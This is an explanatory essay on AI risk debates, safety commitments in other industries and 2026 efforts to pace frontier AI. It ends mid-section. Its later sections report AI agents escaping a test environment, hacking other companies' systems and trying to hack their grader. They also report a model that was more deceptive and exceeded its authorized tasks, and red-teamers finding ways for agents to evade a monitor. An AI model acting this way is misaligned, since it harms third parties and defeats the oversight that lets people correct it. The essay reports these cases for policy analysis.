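*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a test of whether experts disagree only because they have not listened to each other for long enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposite views. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material,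 argued online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

In a debate between people concerned about AI risk and skeptics, both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

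Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said somebody had, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how far apart experts usually are.

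The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's view, and preferred those that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

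Even a good crux does little because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The institute gives the example of a concerned person at 25% who sees one chance in five of a reassuring result. That result would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and any other would raise it to 29.7% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). This person therefore doesn't expect to get the news that would bring them much closer to the skeptics. At least half of the participants in each group found a question that was about this informative to them, but the two groups usually cared about different questions. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI that actually sought power. The escape of OpenAI's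 agents from a test environment in July 2026 is closer to what the skeptics asked for than any theoretical argument is.

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

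The disagreement rested on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that on most continents, many large animals died out soon after humans arrived, and it expected a more intelligent newcomer to be just as dangerous to us. No test that ends in 2030 is likely to show which starting point is right.

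This disagreement may matter less for policy than it seems. Several skeptics regarded even a 1% risk as high, and one thought governments should respond to it exactly as they would to 25%. In RAND's survey, by contrast, gun experts' different predictions led them to opposite conclusions about laws. Cheap precautions may therefore not require agreement on the probability, though expensive ones do. The concerned group's 20% risk by 2100 averages about 0.3% a year, far below the 2% at which the profit-seeking companies in the earlier invented example begin to prefer pacing.

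### Loss of control, slow diffusion and present harms

Many of the people most worried about AI fear a loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop systems whose goals conflict with human ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lays out the usual case. Developers train a system toward a measurable objective, and it may meet that objective in a way that violates their intent. More capable systems can find more ways to do this. A system may also behave well in training, then act on other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. The abilities that make it useful would help it pursue those priorities, since a system that writes good code could write code to copy itself, and one that understands people could manipulate them. Finally, nobody can learn from a mistake that ends civilization, so waiting for proof is the wrong policy.

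The case is strongest on that last point, and its main weakness is that it depends on many steps. Suppose disaster requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, gets 33% for the whole chain. Someone who gives each step 50% gets 3%. Their estimates differ by about a factor of ten, even though both find every step plausible.

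The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products, persuading people to use them and reorganizing companies around them. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, society has time to notice problems and fix them.

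Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that an AI system can do great damage only if people give it access to important things, and that businesses have reason to refuse until it has proved reliable in less important work. They do not think competition always erodes safety. Uber and Cruise gave up on driverless taxis after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

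They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering quickly. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few licensed companies because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. So they see a new danger in restrictions that people who fear loss of control see as protection. Because this disagreement about facts leads to opposite remedies, the two sides can't simply compromise.

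The best evidence for the normal technology view comes from hospitals, factories and offices, where regulators, habits and old equipment slow the adoption of new technology. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready, so the view is less reassuring about AI that speeds up AI development.

A different group of critics thinks that present harms deserve priority. Biased systems already influence who gets a job or a loan, fraudsters already clone voices, and by 2025 a public database listed more than a thousand incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers can study these cases and identify the victims, who often have little power to object. One expert in the Delphi study pointed out that a bank using a biased system is less exposed to harm than the applicant it turns down. Because attention and money are limited, these critics argue that the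 time a legislature spends on hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for protecting people like that applicant. But present harms can be more urgent to fund now even if they are not the larger danger, and the critics don't need to show that catastrophe is impossible.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that papers on AI ethics and AI safety rarely engage substantially with the other field, although this dispute is often described as a feud between the two. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they used a language model to judge how 3,555 papers, drawn in roughly equal numbers from the two fields, treated the other field. Of these, 95.4% did not engage with it in any substantial way. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers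 to attack.

The fields have more in common than this suggests. Both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. The papers that discuss races between developers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Judging by the percentages that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report, this agreement comes from only about two dozen papers. The sorting of papers into small categories is also imprecise. The two researchers' scores at first matched the model's only moderately well, and matched better after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. Still, the dispute seems to be less about whether racing is harmful than about which problems get funded, which makes it a distributive conflict.

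### Why evidence settles little

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a die to show how missing evidence affects a probability estimate. If you know that one side has a star and two have none, but you can't see the other three, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A single number would hide how much you don't know. CSET therefore proposes reporting both the low end of the range, which it calls belief, and the high end, which it calls plausibility. Two experts who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 20% may have the same evidence but make different guesses about what remains unknown.

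Researchers can test models for dangerous abilities, but a test measures a stand-in for the event people fear. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it has a skill, not that it would attack a real network, and a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers in each field that engaged with the other, and about three quarters of those on each side questioned what such evaluations can establish. One safety paper, for instance, warned that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead be detecting something as simple as the word "not".

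Forecasts of AI progress also have a poor record, mostly because they were too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

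LEAP's panel had the same trouble. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. The panel has updated slowly, and over nine months the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

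The superforecasters' errors about AI progress weaken any low estimate of catastrophic risk that depends on slow progress. The revenue figures also challenge the normal technology view, because they are evidence of adoption, which test scores are not. But the forecasting errors don't prove that the superforecasters are wrong about catastrophe too. The skeptics of 2023 already expected very powerful AI this century. They doubted that it would kill everyone, and benchmark scores have little bearing on that doubt. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament on existential risks, leaves open whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views of long-term risk.

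Some of the best evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Such findings help people judge whether loss of control is a near danger, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

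The reason for the secrecy is plausible, since a company that publishes a way to go faster helps its rivals and speeds up the race. Yet the same secrecy keeps those rivals, and governments, from seeing why they might want to slow down. It also lets a company withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which kind it is withholding. They have to trust METR, which also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its internal threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

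### Acting early or acting late

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts write it, with advice from representatives of over 30 countries. It resembles the climate panel's reviews on a smaller scale, and it assesses evidence without recommending particular policies. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on thin evidence, their rules may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may not arrive until a disaster has happened.

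Slowing AI needlessly and waiting too long to act on its risks can both do serious harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress, so a needless delay could also lead to deaths. But waiting helps only if good evidence arrives in time. The adversarial collaboration's results are discouraging, since one of the best cruxes its participants found would close only a twentieth of the gap between their views by 2030.

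In the second edition, published in February 2026, the writers agreed on a good deal. AI had improved quickly at mathematics, coding and working on its own, but it still failed at some tasks that look easy. Criminals were using it for fraud, and attackers were using it in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a good test result before release less reassuring.

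The writers left open how fast AI would improve by 2030, whether it would help attackers more than defenders, and how many jobs it would displace. They also reported that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving at some of them. Experts agreed most about harms that had already begun and least about loss of control, which many supporters of pacing fear most.

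The first edition, in January 2025, mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which precautions, or governments can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Rivals who disagree about the odds could still accept the first, since those who expect no warning signs also expect never to have to take the precautions. The second is harder to agree on because it shifts the burden of proof to developers. With so little evidence available, whoever has to prove their case will usually fail, so developers and their critics each have a reason to insist that the other side supply the proof.

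## Voluntary safety commitments in chemicals, nuclear power and AI

Companies can promise precautions before anyone has proved they are needed. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, but too recently for anyone to measure whether they prevent harm. The American nuclear industry began making similar promises after a disaster in 1979, and the chemical industry after one in 1984, so researchers have had decades to study the results.

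### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public trust in American chemical companies was already falling, and Bhopal lowered it further. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company with a clean record suffered for its rivals' accidents and could not repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group in the United States, adopted the Responsible Care program and required every member to take part.

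The association's members accepted six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much, and a plan to use less office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". During the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short.

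King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used a federal register in which factories report their toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

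The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, so they had more reputation to protect. They also polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. In one analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference, but it relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither analysis produced evidence that the program helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would probably have made anyway.

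King and Lenox admit that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others did, which would make them look dirtier. But they also suggest that dirty companies may have a reason to join: if outsiders can't tell members apart, a poor performer can share the others' good reputation without doing the work. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company harmed other chemical companies more after the industry's crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. The program therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. Unlike fishermen, who would still run out of fish if they protected only their reputation, chemical companies can prosper if the public merely believes that their plants are clean.

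Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 were even worse on pollution, suggesting that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The program appears to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a drop of 69%. Another method gave an effect about a fifth as large, which would still save the industry $180 million a year. The results may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors.

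King and Lenox thought such a program might need well-informed outsiders who could punish members that cheated. By 2002, the program's defenders were pointing to a new management system and a security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

Third-party certification doesn't seem to have helped either. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certifiers examined how a company managed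 safety and pollution, and a company can have good procedures for reducing waste without reducing it much. They also had little power over a company that did badly. Certification supplied only impartial checks, but King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs combine such checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

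### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities shared a reputation, as the chemical companies did, so another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of their plants.

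Around 2010, when there were 66 nuclear sites, the institute inspected each one every two years. It sent about 20 people, a mix of its own staff, industry employees on long loans and experts from other utilities. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where they watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. The institute then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at that meeting. A 5 was supposed to lead to a shutdown, but the institute had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

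The mutual company that insures the utilities' plants also charges more for plants with poor grades. No utility has ever left the institute. The insurer requires any that does to arrange equivalent oversight, and would probably consider cancelling that utility's coverage.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the legal power that the institute lacks. In the mid-1980s the institute's inspectors repeatedly reported safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers slept on the job, and were not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by the institute condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs. The other utilities learned that the institute's private criticism could have public consequences.

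The institute describes its current methods in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It still grades plants from 1 to 5, but full peer reviews now alternate with smaller visits, and plants with good records get less attention. If a utility breaks federal rules and doesn't report it, the institute makes sure the NRC finds out. It can also suspend a member. It shares its reports with the utilities and their insurer but not with the public.

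In January 2026, just under 70% of nuclear plants were in the category that gets the least oversight from INPO, which wants 90% there by 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The high share could mean that plants have become safer or that INPO has become less strict. Outsiders cannot check which, because INPO's reports are secret.

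American reactors have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in the 1980s. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the institute, because every utility joined and the government was also supervising them all. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, so the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is better than the evidence that the nuclear institute succeeded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some of the institute's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an organization the utilities pay for can be impartial.

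If the institute did work, it had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point to the NRC's power to punish, the small number of utilities, and the regulation that limited competition between them. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by sharing a safety lesson with one in Illinois. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete for the same customers worldwide, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal how a model works.

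Insurance might give AI companies a similar incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, and proposes a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Because it would insure a few large companies against catastrophes, it would have a reason to monitor their precautions. Trout expects this to happen only if the government makes such insurance compulsory. He works for an AI underwriting company, so he has an interest in the idea. An insurer would also have to price an event that has never happened.

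### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. The promises included letting outsiders help test their models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased models from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, so a zero isn't proof of neglect. But if rivals can't see whether a company keeps its promise, the promise gives them little reason to be careful themselves.

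Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The forum helps companies that already want to be careful, but its founders did not give it the power to inspect and grade its members, as the nuclear institute can.

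The promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all, and the text made no exception for what rivals might do.

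*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, counts twelve companies with such frameworks by February 2026. Several signatories, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, missed the deadline. Publishing a framework is also relatively easy, since each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety document. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

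### If a rival goes first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. All three have since changed what they promise to do if a rival is less careful.

| Company | First framework | Later wording about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities, except perhaps in an extreme emergency | 2026: promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors are demonstrably careful |
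| OpenAI | 2023: release no model whose risk is still "high" after safeguards | 2025: may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold, or add further checks, until safeguards are ready | 2025: may make its own safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's April 2025 revision set the clearest conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. If every developer adopted this rule and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But one careless company that never adopted the rule is enough to let all the others lower their safeguards to just above its level. Google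 DeepMind's February 2025 wording described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and didn't set comparable conditions.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its policy that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the US government to regulate. It released a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

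Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

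In an appendix, Anthropic makes two promises that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

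These conditions may already matter. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the July policy also uses to define "highly capable". OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that clear evidence of a lead seems unlikely. Strong evidence that every competitor is careful would be just as hard to get without evaluators inside each company. In the assurance game between Alder and Birch, caution was the better choice for Alder if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that Birch would be careful. Anthropic's promise requires a probability much closer to certainty, so it may never take effect even if all the companies would prefer to slow down together.

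City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. This roughly describes what Anthropic promises, though the company may still choose to halt. Others think less has changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned it might if others made no similar commitments. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critical essay about an earlier version, had argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice.

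GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its safety commitments as an excuse to weaken their own, but on balance it would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make promises they won't keep. A promise that people wrongly believe is binding can do harm, because legislators may think a law is unnecessary. But if Anthropic admits that it won't stop alone, its rivals have less reason to believe that stopping would be safe for them.

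OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier footnote both rest on the idea that one more unsafe model adds little danger when another is already available. Suppose one unguarded model leads to 100 successful cyberattacks a year, and a second adds only 10 because most attackers need just one. The second company can correctly say that it has made little difference. But if the first company then restores its safeguards, attacks fall only from 110 to 100, instead of from 100 to zero. Each company's safeguards now prevent few attacks unless the other restores its own, so neither has much reason to go first.

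### The European code

The European Union backs its voluntary AI code with a law. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

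By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, along with many smaller companies. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI said other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

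Meta and xAI objected to the code's requirements and the burden these would place on them. Neither argued that it would be careful only if its rivals were, so better information about competitors wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can demand information, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a large company, the maximum fine is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by skipping a safety test might accept the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat. The Commission has had these powers for only four months,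 so it is too early to tell whether it will play the role for AI that the NRC has played for nuclear power.

### Two companies that acted alone

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

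OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were free to continue. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into other companies' systems in July. News of the decision came a day before the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI, so OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible.

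Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The precaution suits an open-weight model, because users can strip out many other safeguards once they have the model's parameters. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking. Moonshot also lost little commercially. On December 3 its model led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

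Both companies acted without waiting for an agreement, so some AI companies can make sacrifices alone. But the sacrifices were small, and neither company faced anything like the boycott of Smith & Wesson.

Whether a company is careful depends partly on how much business it would lose. In Alder and Birch's prisoner's dilemma, a company that was careful alone earned $2 billion while its fast rival earned $10 billion, so both chose to be fast. Suppose instead that the careful company earns $5.5 billion and the fast one earns $6.5 billion, while the chances of a disaster and the $20 billion loss stay the same. If Birch is fast, Alder now expects $3.5 billion from being careful and $3 billion from being fast. If Birch is careful, Alder expects $6 billion from being careful and $4.5 billion from being fast. Caution is the better choice either way, so the companies don't need to trust each other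 or sign an agreement.

OpenAI's delay lasted weeks, and Moonshot did not have to delay at all to remove its training data. Many useful precautions may set a company back as little, and competition is a weak excuse for skipping them. A long pause at the frontier is different if the executives are right about how much a lead is worth, because a rival could pull ahead for a year. The executives say no company can accept that kind of loss alone.

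## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI together

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Citing an investigation that METR published in August, Amodei describes a swarm of agents that acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". By his account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

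The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

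On July 28, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this was the right choice, because people could sign the letter without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, with SpaceX notably absent.

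The broad wording also hid disagreements. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for decades, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from agents that break out of a test to machines that replace humanity. People worried about the first danger would want very different tools from people worried about the second.

In September, state lawmakers wrote a letter asking for a mutually agreed framework, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. Then, at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Berkowitz's timing, Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The leaders of four rival companies had endorsed a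 slower pace within nine hours, but none of the replies specified how much slower or for how long.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

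His first step is for each company to admit embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

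Both companies have since started. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

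Outsiders with deep access can find problems that a company has missed or neglected. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

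Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank, and that the comparison fails without such penalties. The history of the nuclear industry supports his view, since the operators' institute could not get the Peach Bottom plant to change until the government shut it down.

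Even without penalties, a published report would help in an assurance game, where the companies lack only trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would learn from the same report that it can safely take advantage of its rivals. Redactions are a problem in either case. A rival most wants to know how fast a company is moving and why, and that is what Anthropic has been least willing to let METR publish.

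### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second step is coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, which would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. He wrote in September that some of this would need help from governments. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law should contain:

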